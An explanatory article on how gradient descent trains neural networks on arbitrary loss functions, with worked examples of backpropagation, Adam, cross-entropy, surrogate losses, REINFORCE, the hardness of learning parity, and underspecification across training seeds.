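# Explaining the behaviour of models trained by gradient descent on arbitrary loss functions

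## Models, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and gradient descent is the usual way of setting them. A computer measures the network's error on some examples, works out which small change to the numbers would reduce that error fastest, makes the change, and repeats. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy suggested the method in 1847. Nearly every AI system in wide use today, including chatbots and image generators, is trained with some version of it.

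Developers choose the loss function and the rule for updating a network's parameters, but training produces the computation that the finished network carries out. A developer can therefore have every parameter, know the rule that set each one, and still be unable to explain why the network gave a particular answer.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reduce a training run to four ingredients (an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule). They point out that a researcher can inspect all of them and record every intermediate value. They argue that a trained model's behaviour is still hard to explain because these ingredients, though simple to write down, interact in complex ways.

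### The parts of a network

The architecture is the fixed sequence of operations that the function performs. The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers used in those operations. A model is an architecture with a specific value for each parameter.

Most networks consist of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. Each hidden unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of multiplying and adding. When a trained model is in use, its weights stay fixed while its activations change with the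 input.

A loss function measures a model's error during training by turning its outputs into one number, where lower is better by the chosen measure. For a model that predicts a quantity, a standard loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. Gradient descent updates each parameter by subtracting its slope times a small constant, the learning rate.

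### One step by hand

A simple case is the model f(x) = wx, which has a single weight w. Its one training example has input x = 2 and correct answer y = 6. The weight starts at w = 1.

The model outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared loss is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (wx − y) × x, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The model now outputs 3.6 and the loss is 5.76.

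A second step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Each step cuts the remaining error by 40 per cent, so w approaches 3, where the loss is zero. This works only if the learning rate is small enough, because the slope is a reliable guide only near the current weight. At a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to w = 5.8, raising the loss to 31.36, and each later step would raise it further. In this example, any learning rate above 0.25 makes training diverge.

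### Slopes through many layers

With one weight, finding the slope takes a line of school calculus. In a network with many layers, a weight near the input affects the loss through every layer after it, so finding its slope requires a systematic method. Backpropagation does this by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. By the chain rule, if u affects the loss through h, the slope of the loss with respect to u is the slope of the loss with respect to h multiplied by the slope of h with respect to u.

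Suppose the model first computes h = ux and then outputs vh, with u = 1, v = 0.5 and the same example as before. Running forwards, h is 2, the output is 1 and the loss is 25. Now go backwards:

- The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (1 − 6) = −10.
- The output is v times h, so the slope for v is −10 × 2 = −20, and the slope for h is −10 × 0.5 = −5.
- Since h is u times x, the slope for u is −5 × 2 = −10.

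The calculation worked out the figure −10 at the output once and used it twice. In a deep network, this reuse saves an enormous amount of arithmetic, but it requires keeping the activations from the forward run in memory for the backward run. Kingma and Ba (2014) note in *Adam* that computing the slopes for all the parameters takes the same order of computation as evaluating the function once. Training at today's scale would be infeasible otherwise. Backpropagation requires each operation to have a slope to multiply by, which some objectives lack.

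### From one weight to billions

When the training set is large, it is impractical to average the gradient over every example before each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead averages it over a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples. Its steps are noisy, and a step that lowers the loss on one minibatch may raise it on the next. The starting weights are also random. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices so that someone else can repeat the run. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that reruns part of the training of the open language model OLMo 2, lists seed 42 for the order of its 576 data files.

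Minibatches can be large. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 552 billion parameters in its main network. It was trained on 45 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 100.6 million tokens in each minibatch, or roughly 450,000 steps. The learning rate rises to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 steps, stays there for more than half the run, and then falls to a tenth of that value.

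The one-weight model's loss, plotted against w, was a parabola with a single lowest point. The loss of a deep network, plotted against billions of weights, has a more complicated shape, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find its lowest point. Training can also go wrong partway through. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's engineers report that the loss would suddenly spike while they were training two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, and that going back to an earlier state did not stop the spikes from recurring. They found two fixes, one of which caps extreme values inside the network, but they say that why the fixes work remains an open question.

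The gradient step is the same whatever the loss function. The computer runs the model forwards, computes the loss, works backwards through the model to find the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves each weight slightly against its slope. Nobody specifies what a given neuron is for at any point in this process.

### Adam

Plain SGD uses one learning rate for all the parameters, and this is awkward when some slopes are thousands of times steeper than others. Adam, the optimiser that Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, gets round this by keeping two running averages for each parameter: one of its recent gradients, m, and one of their squares, v. Each step moves the parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second:

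θ_new = θ_old − α · m / (√v + ε)

Here θ is the parameter, α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so the formula uses versions corrected for that starting value. Kingma and Ba recommend defaults of α = 0.001 and decay rates of 0.9 for the first average and 0.999 for the second, so the average of squares covers many more past steps.

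In the one-weight model, again with a learning rate of 0.05, m is −16 and √v is 16 on Adam's first step, so w moves by almost exactly 0.05, from 1 to 1.05. Plain gradient descent moved it to 1.8. If the loss is multiplied by a thousand, Adam takes the same step, while plain gradient descent takes one a thousand times longer. The learning rate therefore acts as a rough cap on how far any parameter moves in one step. A parameter moves by nearly that much each step if its slope keeps the same sign from one minibatch to the next, and hardly moves if the sign keeps changing.

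Variants of Adam are still in daily use, including AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at every step. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* used AdamW for a minority of the parameters and a newer rule, Muon, for the large weight matrices. Muon starts from the same gradients as AdamW but rescales the update to each matrix as a whole instead of treating each number separately.

### How a language model gets its weights

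A present-day language model is a network that takes text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 375 billion parameters in 61 layers and a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. Such a model is trained in several stages, each starting from the final weights of the previous one, and most of the training uses three kinds of objective.

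**Next-token prediction.** In pre-training, the loss at each position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39, one half gives 0.69, and one gives zero. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the same objective as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise. The K2-Horizon team trained its largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. The team then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, a phase that developers call mid-training.

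**Fine-tuning on examples.** After pre-training, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore collect demonstrations, each a request with a good response, and train the model on them. The loss is nearly the same as in pre-training. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) writes it as the next-token loss with a weight on each token, 1 if the model should imitate the token and 0 if not. In that paper's setting, where a model can run programs, earlier work commonly gives the programs' output a weight of 0. For a chatbot, developers usually do the same for the user's words.

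**Reinforcement learning.** The model generates its own attempts instead of imitating text. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can check whether the final answer matches. The program's output has no gradient with respect to the weights, so the update uses the gradient of the probabilities of the tokens that the model generated. In a common version, the model produces a group of attempts at one problem, and the computer compares each reward with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the two above-average attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every reward equals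 the average and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

The order and number of stages vary. DeepSeek describes the standard recipe as fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then distillation, which trains one model to match the output probabilities of others. The K2-Horizon team instead started with reinforcement learning, run separately for five domains such as search and tool use. They then merged the five models by combining their weights, and finished by fine-tuning on demonstrations to improve the areas that were still weak. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage in the middle, with a loss that falls as the better of two responses becomes more probable relative to the worse.

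The update rule can stay much the same across training stages. The OLMo 2 rerun uses AdamW for mid-training, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, while the data, the objective and a few settings change.

### Two questions about a trained model

Someone who asks for an explanation of what a model does may want either of two things. One is the mechanism: how does the trained model compute its output from its input? The other is the development: why did training produce a model that computes it that way? *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) takes this distinction from the zoologist Niko Tinbergen, who in 1963 separated the question of what inside an animal causes a behaviour from the question of how the behaviour develops during its life. (Tinbergen had two more, about function and evolution.)

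For f(x) = wx, both answers are short. The trained model multiplies its input by 3. It does so because 3 is the only weight with zero loss on the example, and the learning rate was small enough for training to reach it. In larger models, you can know one answer without knowing the other, as you can with people. For example, a commuter might drive to work the long way, by the river, turning left at the bakery and crossing at the second bridge. They take this route out of habit, because the main road was closed in the month they started the job. Knowing about the closure would not help anyone predict what the commuter will do if the bakery takes down its sign. A colleague who started in the same month may count streets instead, and losing the sign would not affect them. A passenger who wrote down every turn could not learn from the list that the main road had been closed.

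Most work on the insides of networks treats the trained model as static, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that a science of AI must study training, gives the example of circuits, which are sets of connected internal parts that together carry out a step of computation. When researchers find a circuit in the small language model GPT-2 Small, they typically do not know whether it also exists in the next larger model, in a copy trained from another seed, or halfway through training. Simon and colleagues see room for a division of labour, with the study of mechanisms as the biology of deep learning and a mathematical theory of training as its physics. That theory is at an early stage. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) observes that it is hard to foresee how a given choice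 of starting weights will affect training, even when the algorithm, settings, data and code are all known.

The two questions also need different evidence. A researcher can start studying mechanism with only the final weights, but studying development also requires the training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Developers rarely release either. Two exceptions are Olmo 3, whose stages, checkpoints and data points are all public, and *K2-Horizon*, whose six models come with a total of 380 checkpoints.

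## How one training method serves almost any objective

When a computer works backwards through a network, the loss function affects the calculation only through the slope of the loss with respect to the output. In the two-weight example, where the output was too low, squared error gave a slope of −10 at the output, and so −20 for v and −10 for u. If the developer switches to absolute error, the distance between output and answer, the slope at the output becomes −1, because raising the output a little shortens the distance by the same amount. The computer then does the same multiplications as before to get −2 for v and −1 for u, and the rest of the training program stays the same.

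Developers use many different loss functions. Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues (2023) define 43 in *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning*, for predicting quantities, classifying, ranking, generating new data and other tasks. They write that gradient descent needs a loss with a derivative, but that there are workarounds. For example, absolute error has no derivative where the output equals the answer, but a program can use any slope between −1 and 1 at that point. Many common losses are convex (bowl-shaped) as functions of the output, but generally not as functions of a deep network's weights.

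### Same data, different best answers

Suppose the training set contains the same input three times, with targets 0, 0 and 9. The network gives only one output for each input, so it cannot match all three targets, and the loss function determines which compromise is best.

If a model gives the same output c for targets of 0, 0 and 9, its total squared error is 2c² + (9 − c)². The slope of this loss is 6c − 18, which is zero at c = 3, the mean of the targets. The total absolute error for c between 0 and 9 is 2c + (9 − c), or 9 + c, which is smallest at c = 0, the median. The results differ because squared error gives distant targets more weight. At c = 3, the three squared errors have slopes of 6, 6 and −12, which cancel out. The three absolute errors have slopes of 1, 1 and −1, so the two nearby targets outweigh the distant one and the output moves down.

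The quantile loss, a lopsided version of absolute error, gives another answer. It can add 0.9 for each unit a prediction is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high. The best output is then the 90th percentile, which is 9 for these targets.

The distinction between mean and median also matters when people compare forecasters. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) scores five forecasters on predictions of how long an event will take. When they forecast the mean, squared error and absolute error ranked different forecasters first. When they gave medians instead, absolute error ranked first the same forecaster that had led under squared error.

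Under absolute error, successful training should produce a prediction of 0 for the input above, even though that may look like a failure to learn the third example.

### Cross-entropy and true probabilities

Classifiers and language models output probabilities, and developers usually train them with cross-entropy, which is the next-token loss extended to any set of possible answers.

Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "tea" 75 per cent of the time and "coffee" 25 per cent of the time. If the model gives "tea" a probability of p, its average loss is

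L(p) = −0.75 log p − 0.25 log(1 − p)

The slope is −0.75/p + 0.25/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.75, where the average loss is 0.56. The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.16 at p = 0.99, so putting nearly all the probability on the more likely word gives a higher loss than splitting it evenly between the two words.

The same holds for any number of possible words. If the true probabilities are q and the model's are p, the average loss exceeds its minimum by the sum of q log(q/p) over all words. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

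Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to weather forecasting. In 1950 Glenn Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and he proposed the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Brier's score also has its minimum at 0.75 in the example above. For probabilities that depend on an input, Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that a strictly proper rule has its lowest expected value when, and only when, the model gives the true conditional probabilities for essentially every input.

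The theorem assumes an average over the whole population of examples and a model that can represent the true probabilities. Real training has a finite dataset and a limited network, so the choice of rule still matters, because different proper rules rank imperfect forecasts differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. The theorem also concerns only outputs, so any internal computation that produces the true probabilities has the same minimal loss.

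### Smooth substitutes for a count of errors

Developers often care about a quantity with no useful slope, such as a classifier's share of wrong answers. The corresponding loss for one example, the 0–1 loss, is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A tiny change to a weight almost never changes whether an answer is right, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) notes that the derivative "is zero wherever it is defined". Gradient descent on this loss would therefore leave the weights where they started.

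The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a substitute that has useful slopes and is low when the error count is low. Suppose the network outputs one number, the label is +1 or −1, and the sign of the output is the network's answer. The margin is the output times the label, so it is positive when the answer is right. Two common surrogates are the hinge loss and the logistic loss. The hinge loss is the larger of zero and 1 minus the margin. The logistic loss is the logarithm of 1 + e^(−margin), taken here in base 2.

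| Margin | 0–1 loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

Both surrogates are always at least as large as the 0–1 loss, a property that *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work. An average hinge loss of 0.03 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 3 per cent.

When the classes overlap, no classifier can get close to zero errors, so the guarantee has to take another form. Researchers call a surrogate consistent if pushing it towards its minimum always pushes the error rate towards its minimum too. Frank cites a 2006 theorem that a convex surrogate is consistent exactly when its derivative at a margin of zero exists and is negative. The hinge and logistic losses meet this condition. A loss that is zero for every positive margin and rises in a straight line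 below zero does not, because it has a kink at zero. A network can minimise that loss without classifying anything, by outputting 0 for every input.

A consistent surrogate can still give only a weak guarantee about the error rate. For the hinge loss, a model within 0.01 of the lowest possible average loss has an error rate within one percentage point of the best possible. Smoothly curved losses generally give weaker guarantees, where the gap in error rate may be as large as the square root of the gap in loss. No convex loss is consistent for every data distribution if the aim is to keep errors low even when an adversary can alter each input slightly, although Frank describes the known counterexample as fairly atypical.

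### Scores that come from people

No formula measures whether a chatbot's reply is helpful. Developers can ask people to rate replies, but people cannot rate millions of them during training, and their ratings have no gradient. Developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings.

In the usual set-up, people see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. The reward model gives each reply a number r, and its loss is −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two replies get equal numbers, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply scores 2 higher, the loss is 0.13. This is cross-entropy again, applied to predicting which reply a person would choose.

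The reward model replaces human judgement with a function that a computer can evaluate millions of times, but any mistakes in it become part of the objective.

A reward model scores a chatbot's finished text, but backpropagation alone cannot turn that score into a gradient for the chatbot's weights. A small change in the weights alters the probabilities from which the chatbot randomly draws each token, but backpropagation cannot pass through the random draw. The same problem arises when a program checks a mathematical answer.

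When a score can't be differentiated, one option is to treat the whole system as a black box, change the weights slightly, and see whether the score improves. Ciampiconi and colleagues list several such methods, including genetic algorithms, and warn that they may scale poorly when there are many parameters. Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses a different method.

### Deriving the REINFORCE estimator

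Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces the answer y, and let R(y) be the reward for that answer. The quantity to increase is the average reward:

J = Σ p(y) R(y)

The sum runs over all possible answers. The weights affect the probabilities, while the reward for a given answer is a fixed number. The gradient is therefore

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y)

For a language model, this sum has far too many terms to compute. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log p = ∇p / p, so ∇p(y) can be replaced with p(y) ∇log p(y):

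∇J = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y)

The sum is now an average over the model's own answers, weighted by how often the model gives them. We can estimate it by drawing an answer, scoring it, and multiplying the score by ∇log p(y). Statisticians call ∇log p the score function, so this is known as the score-function estimator. It is also called REINFORCE, a name that comes from Ronald Williams, who published it in 1992.

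A small example confirms the formula. A model has one parameter θ and chooses answer A with probability p = σ(θ) and answer B otherwise. Answer A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, so the average reward is p. Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0, where p = 0.5.

The estimate uses the slope of log p, which is 1 − p = 0.5, and the slope of log(1 − p), which is −p = −0.5. If the model draws A, the estimate is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it draws B, the estimate is 0 × (−0.5) = 0. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.25, which is the true derivative.

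Neither single estimate was right, however, and this noise is the method's main weakness. Subtracting the average reward, 0.5, before multiplying greatly reduces the noise. Drawing A now gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and drawing B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so in this example every draw gives the exact answer. Subtracting a constant does not change the average estimate, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so their slopes add up to zero. The reinforcement learning described earlier uses a version of this method when it compares each attempt with its group's average.

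The formula also shows how close reinforcement learning is to imitation. Apart from its sign, ∇log p(y) is the gradient of the next-token loss on the text y. A REINFORCE step is therefore a fine-tuning step on text the model wrote, multiplied by a reward that may be negative once the program has subtracted the average reward.

The gradient estimate doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from a compiler, a game or a person. But the reward needs to vary between the answers the model actually gives. If A had a probability of one in a million, nearly every draw would be B, which gives an estimate of zero.

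### What SGD can learn in principle

Changing the loss changes the target of training, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can reach that target. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, SGD can train some neural network to almost the same accuracy. Here "efficient" means that the algorithm's running time and number of examples grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The network's size and the number of training steps are similarly limited. The network needs suitable starting weights, but these do not depend on which function in the class is the right one. The result still holds with a small amount of noise in the updates.

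SGD in this theorem uses one example per step. Abbe and Sandon proved a limit on training that instead averages the gradient over all possible inputs, or over large enough minibatches. With a tiny amount of noise added to each update, such training fails on some functions that other algorithms learn easily. They write that "SGD lets us get the details of single samples", while averaging mixes the samples together.

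Later work showed that this contrast depends on rounding. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) considers gradients with entries between −1 and 1, rounded to multiples of a small number ρ. SGD with b examples per minibatch can again match any efficient learning algorithm if ρ is below 1/(8b), which requires about 13 bits of precision for a minibatch of 1,000. This is roughly because each example contributes 1/b of the average gradient, and coarse rounding erases so small a contribution. Training on the full dataset at every step has the same power if the rounding is fine enough for the size of the dataset. Large minibatches do lose power at low precision, which the paper describes as common in deep learning.

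### Parity, where gradients carry almost no signal

Parity is the standard example of a function that gradient descent fails to learn. The input is a string of n bits, and the label is "odd" or "even" according to the number of 1s in a fixed, secret subset of the positions. The learner sees labelled strings and has to predict the labels of new ones.

This is easy to do without a neural network. Each example gives one equation about the hidden subset, and slightly more than n examples are usually enough to solve for it with textbook algebra.

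Gradient descent has trouble because a partly correct guess does no better than any other wrong guess. Suppose the hidden subset is positions 1 and 3, and a learner guesses position 1 alone. The guess is right when bit 3 is 0 and wrong when it is 1, so it is right exactly half the time. The same is true of every other wrong subset, however much it overlaps with the hidden one, so no small improvement leads towards the solution.

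*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) shows how little the gradient can reveal about the hidden subset. For any fixed weights, the variance of the network's gradient across the possible subsets is at most G²/2^d, where d is the number of input bits and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. At 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion, so the gradient is almost identical whichever subset is the right one. A minibatch would need something like a billion examples to bring its sampling noise down to the size of the signal. The bound applies to every architecture, so a larger network would not help.

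Their experiment agreed with the theory. They trained a network with one hidden layer to compute parity, and at around 30 bits its accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they trained it, even though the network was wide enough to represent any parity function.

Abbe and Sandon proved that noisy full-gradient training fails in a similar way. For large enough n, a network of moderate size trained for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps does better than guessing by at most 2^(−n/10), even if the noise is exponentially small. Difficulty depends on the size of the hidden subset. With 100 bits, there are 161,700 possible subsets of size 3 and about 17 trillion of size 10. The method can learn such functions efficiently only if this size stays fixed as n grows.

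A network can also fit data labelled by parity (whether a count is odd or even) without learning to compute parity. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) describes an experiment on images of a 13 × 13 grid, with each square black or white at random. The label is whether the number of black squares is odd. A network with three hidden layers fit the labels of its 1,000 training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

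### How extra steps make parity learnable

The obstacle disappears if the training data include intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to determine whether the number of downward slopes in a set of small images, each containing one sloping line, was odd or even. When they trained it only on the final answer, it stopped making progress as the number of images in each set grew. When they also trained part of the network to identify which way each line sloped, it learned the task in far fewer steps.

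Language models can get similar help from chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Most language models are transformers, and Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits from examples with every step written out. Training then removes the steps one at a time until the network computes the answer directly, which is computationally hard to learn from inputs and answers alone. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a related result for a deeper transformer, whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the subset's size.

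In Tsilivis and colleagues' experiments on a different task, keeping track of a changing state, the model became less accurate on inputs sampled in an unfamiliar way as it learned to skip more steps. On familiar inputs, it gave the same answers as the model that wrote the steps out, but it evidently computed them differently.

The objective can also change the order in which a model learns. According to *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025), a transformer that learns parity using chain-of-thought learns the steps one after another when trained on demonstrations, but all together when trained with rewards.

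### The argument from generality

These results suggest that knowing a model was trained by gradient descent rules out very little about what it computes, much as knowing that a document was typed rules out very little about its contents. Large networks can represent almost any computation, and gradient descent can train them on almost any objective.

The universality theorem supports this less strongly than it appears to, because its proof depends on networks that nobody trains in practice. SGD can learn parity in such a network because Abbe and Sandon build an algorithm for learning it into the initial weights. Some parts of the network carry out the algorithm's steps, and the design ensures that SGD doesn't change them. Other parts serve as memory, arranged so that an SGD step changes a chosen weight in a controlled way. The network also receives extra random bits, because SGD makes no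 update on an example that the network already gets right, and the missing updates would otherwise distort what it learns.

Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with SGD in this way. They also point out that one set of starting weights can cover every problem learnable within a given limit on time and examples, so the designer doesn't need to know the problem in advance. The design still differs greatly from ordinary practice, where the starting weights are random and the network contains no ready-made algorithm.

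Ordinary training can learn a narrower range of functions, and the data are a large part of the reason. Abbe and Sandon contrast parity with photographs. The objects in a photograph are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights will probably already compute something slightly related to the colour of that pixel, and gradient descent can strengthen that relationship. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) proves that if minibatch SGD can learn a function whatever distribution the inputs come from, then with high probability a weighted sum of random features (quantities computed from the input with randomly chosen settings) can approximate the function too. The number of features needed depends on the number of training steps and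 the numerical precision. If deep networks can do more in practice than these weighted sums can, the structure of real data must be helping them.

The argument is also flawed because a method that can produce any outcome may still produce some outcomes more often than others. Someone who knows how a die is loaded can bet on it profitably, even though it can land on any face.

In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that engineers grow AIs rather than designing them. Engineers write and understand the code that adjusts the numbers making up an AI, but the AI is the numbers themselves. When engineers demand a new ability, the solution they get "is not something an engineer chose with purpose". An expert may therefore know a great deal about the training process but very little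 about the AI it produces.

This accurately describes who chooses what. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and describe the optimiser as stumbling on its answer by trial and error. That fits REINFORCE fairly well, since the model tries answers and training favours those that score highly, but it fits pre-training less well, because backpropagation calculates the direction of every change.

Critics of the broader argument reply that training does not pick at random from all the functions that fit the data. Networks and optimisers have inductive biases, meaning that they tend to arrive at some solutions rather than others, and many researchers think these biases favour simple functions. There is good evidence that some bias exists. Abbe and colleagues observe that a network with many more parameters than training examples typically has many solutions with zero training error, most of which "would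 generalize horribly". Trained networks often do well on new examples, so gradient descent cannot be reaching those solutions at random. A later section covers which solutions it tends to reach.

Yudkowsky and Soares's point about choice still holds despite this reply. A bias towards simple functions makes the outcome more predictable, but the bias is towards what is simple for the network, and the simplest function that fits the training data may not be the one the developers wanted. To predict the outcome, the developers would need to know which functions are simple for the network and how each behaves on inputs the training data did not cover.

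## What a low loss leaves undetermined

A training loss depends only on a model's outputs for the training inputs. A low loss therefore does not determine what the model will output for other inputs, or how it computes any of its outputs.

### Different functions that fit the same data

Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the right answer is the input itself. The function f(x) = x fits these examples perfectly. So does

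f(x) = x + k · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any number k, because the added term is zero at all three inputs. At x = 3 the added term is 6k, so the output is 3 + 6k. That is 3 if k = 0, 9 if k = 1 and 0 if k = −0.5. By choosing k, you can get any output you like at 3, and the training loss is zero every time.

Developers usually check a trained model on examples held out of the training data. Here the check would help only if it included an input other than 0, 1 and 2.

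D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give a more practical example in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A standard model of an epidemic has two parameters, β, which measures how fast infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this rate but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a rate of 0.2 a day, so their forecasts match at the start. Later, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30 per cent with the first pair and about 4.5 per cent with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

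This freedom matters mainly when explaining how a model developed. Since k = 0 and k = 1 have the same loss, the loss cannot explain why training arrived at one rather than the other. The explanation has to involve something else, such as the starting weights, the order of the data, or the optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions more often than others, which is the subject of the next section.

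### Different weights that compute the same function

The two-weight model described earlier computes h = ux and outputs vh. Any pair of weights with uv = 3 gives f(x) = 3x, so we cannot tell from the model's outputs, on any input, whether u and v are 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 0.5 and 6.

Larger networks have many more equivalents. If you swap two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same products in a different order and gets the same sum. Ten hidden neurons can be arranged in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, each of which gives an equivalent network. With ReLU neurons, you can also double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without affecting the output.

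Changes like these are called weight symmetries. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists others for a simple transformer. Its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, can swap places within a layer. The list of numbers that each layer passes to the next can also rotate, like the axes of a graph being turned, as long as the weights that read and write those numbers rotate to match.

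Two networks can also compute the same function by different methods. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) describes software that sets a network's weights directly from a description of a simple program, without training. One of the programs checks whether the brackets in a string are balanced. The transformer version scans right to the first closing bracket, goes back to find its partner, crosses out both and repeats the process. The recurrent version, which updates a fixed set of numbers at each step, keeps a stack of unmatched opening brackets encoded in a single number. Both give the right answer, but reordering the neurons of one network would not turn it into the other.

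Freedom in the weights mainly affects the question of mechanism. A complete record of inputs and outputs would not show whether a network scans back and forth or keeps a stack. Reordering is less of a problem, since it only changes the labels, but it does mean that a finding about neuron 7 need not hold for neuron 7 in a retrained copy. (Whether a single network can have several correct explanations is a separate matter, which comes up later with the testing of explanations.)

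### Retraining with only the seed changed

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To look for this, they trained the same model several times, changing only the random seed or some other choice that should not matter. They confirmed that the resulting models scored almost the same on the held-out test, then compared them on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a property that matters in practice.

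One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The stress tests used distorted versions of the ordinary test images, as well as ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
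| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' scores were spread more than 20 times as widely on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary images were also little use for predicting which copies would handle distortion best, because the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero.

Models with similar accuracy can still disagree often. On ObjectNet, two copies gave different answers for 51 per cent of the images on average, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some disagreement is expected when models are usually wrong, because they can give different wrong answers. With a larger classifier that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images, disagreement fell to 25 per cent on ObjectNet and 9 per cent on the ordinary photographs.

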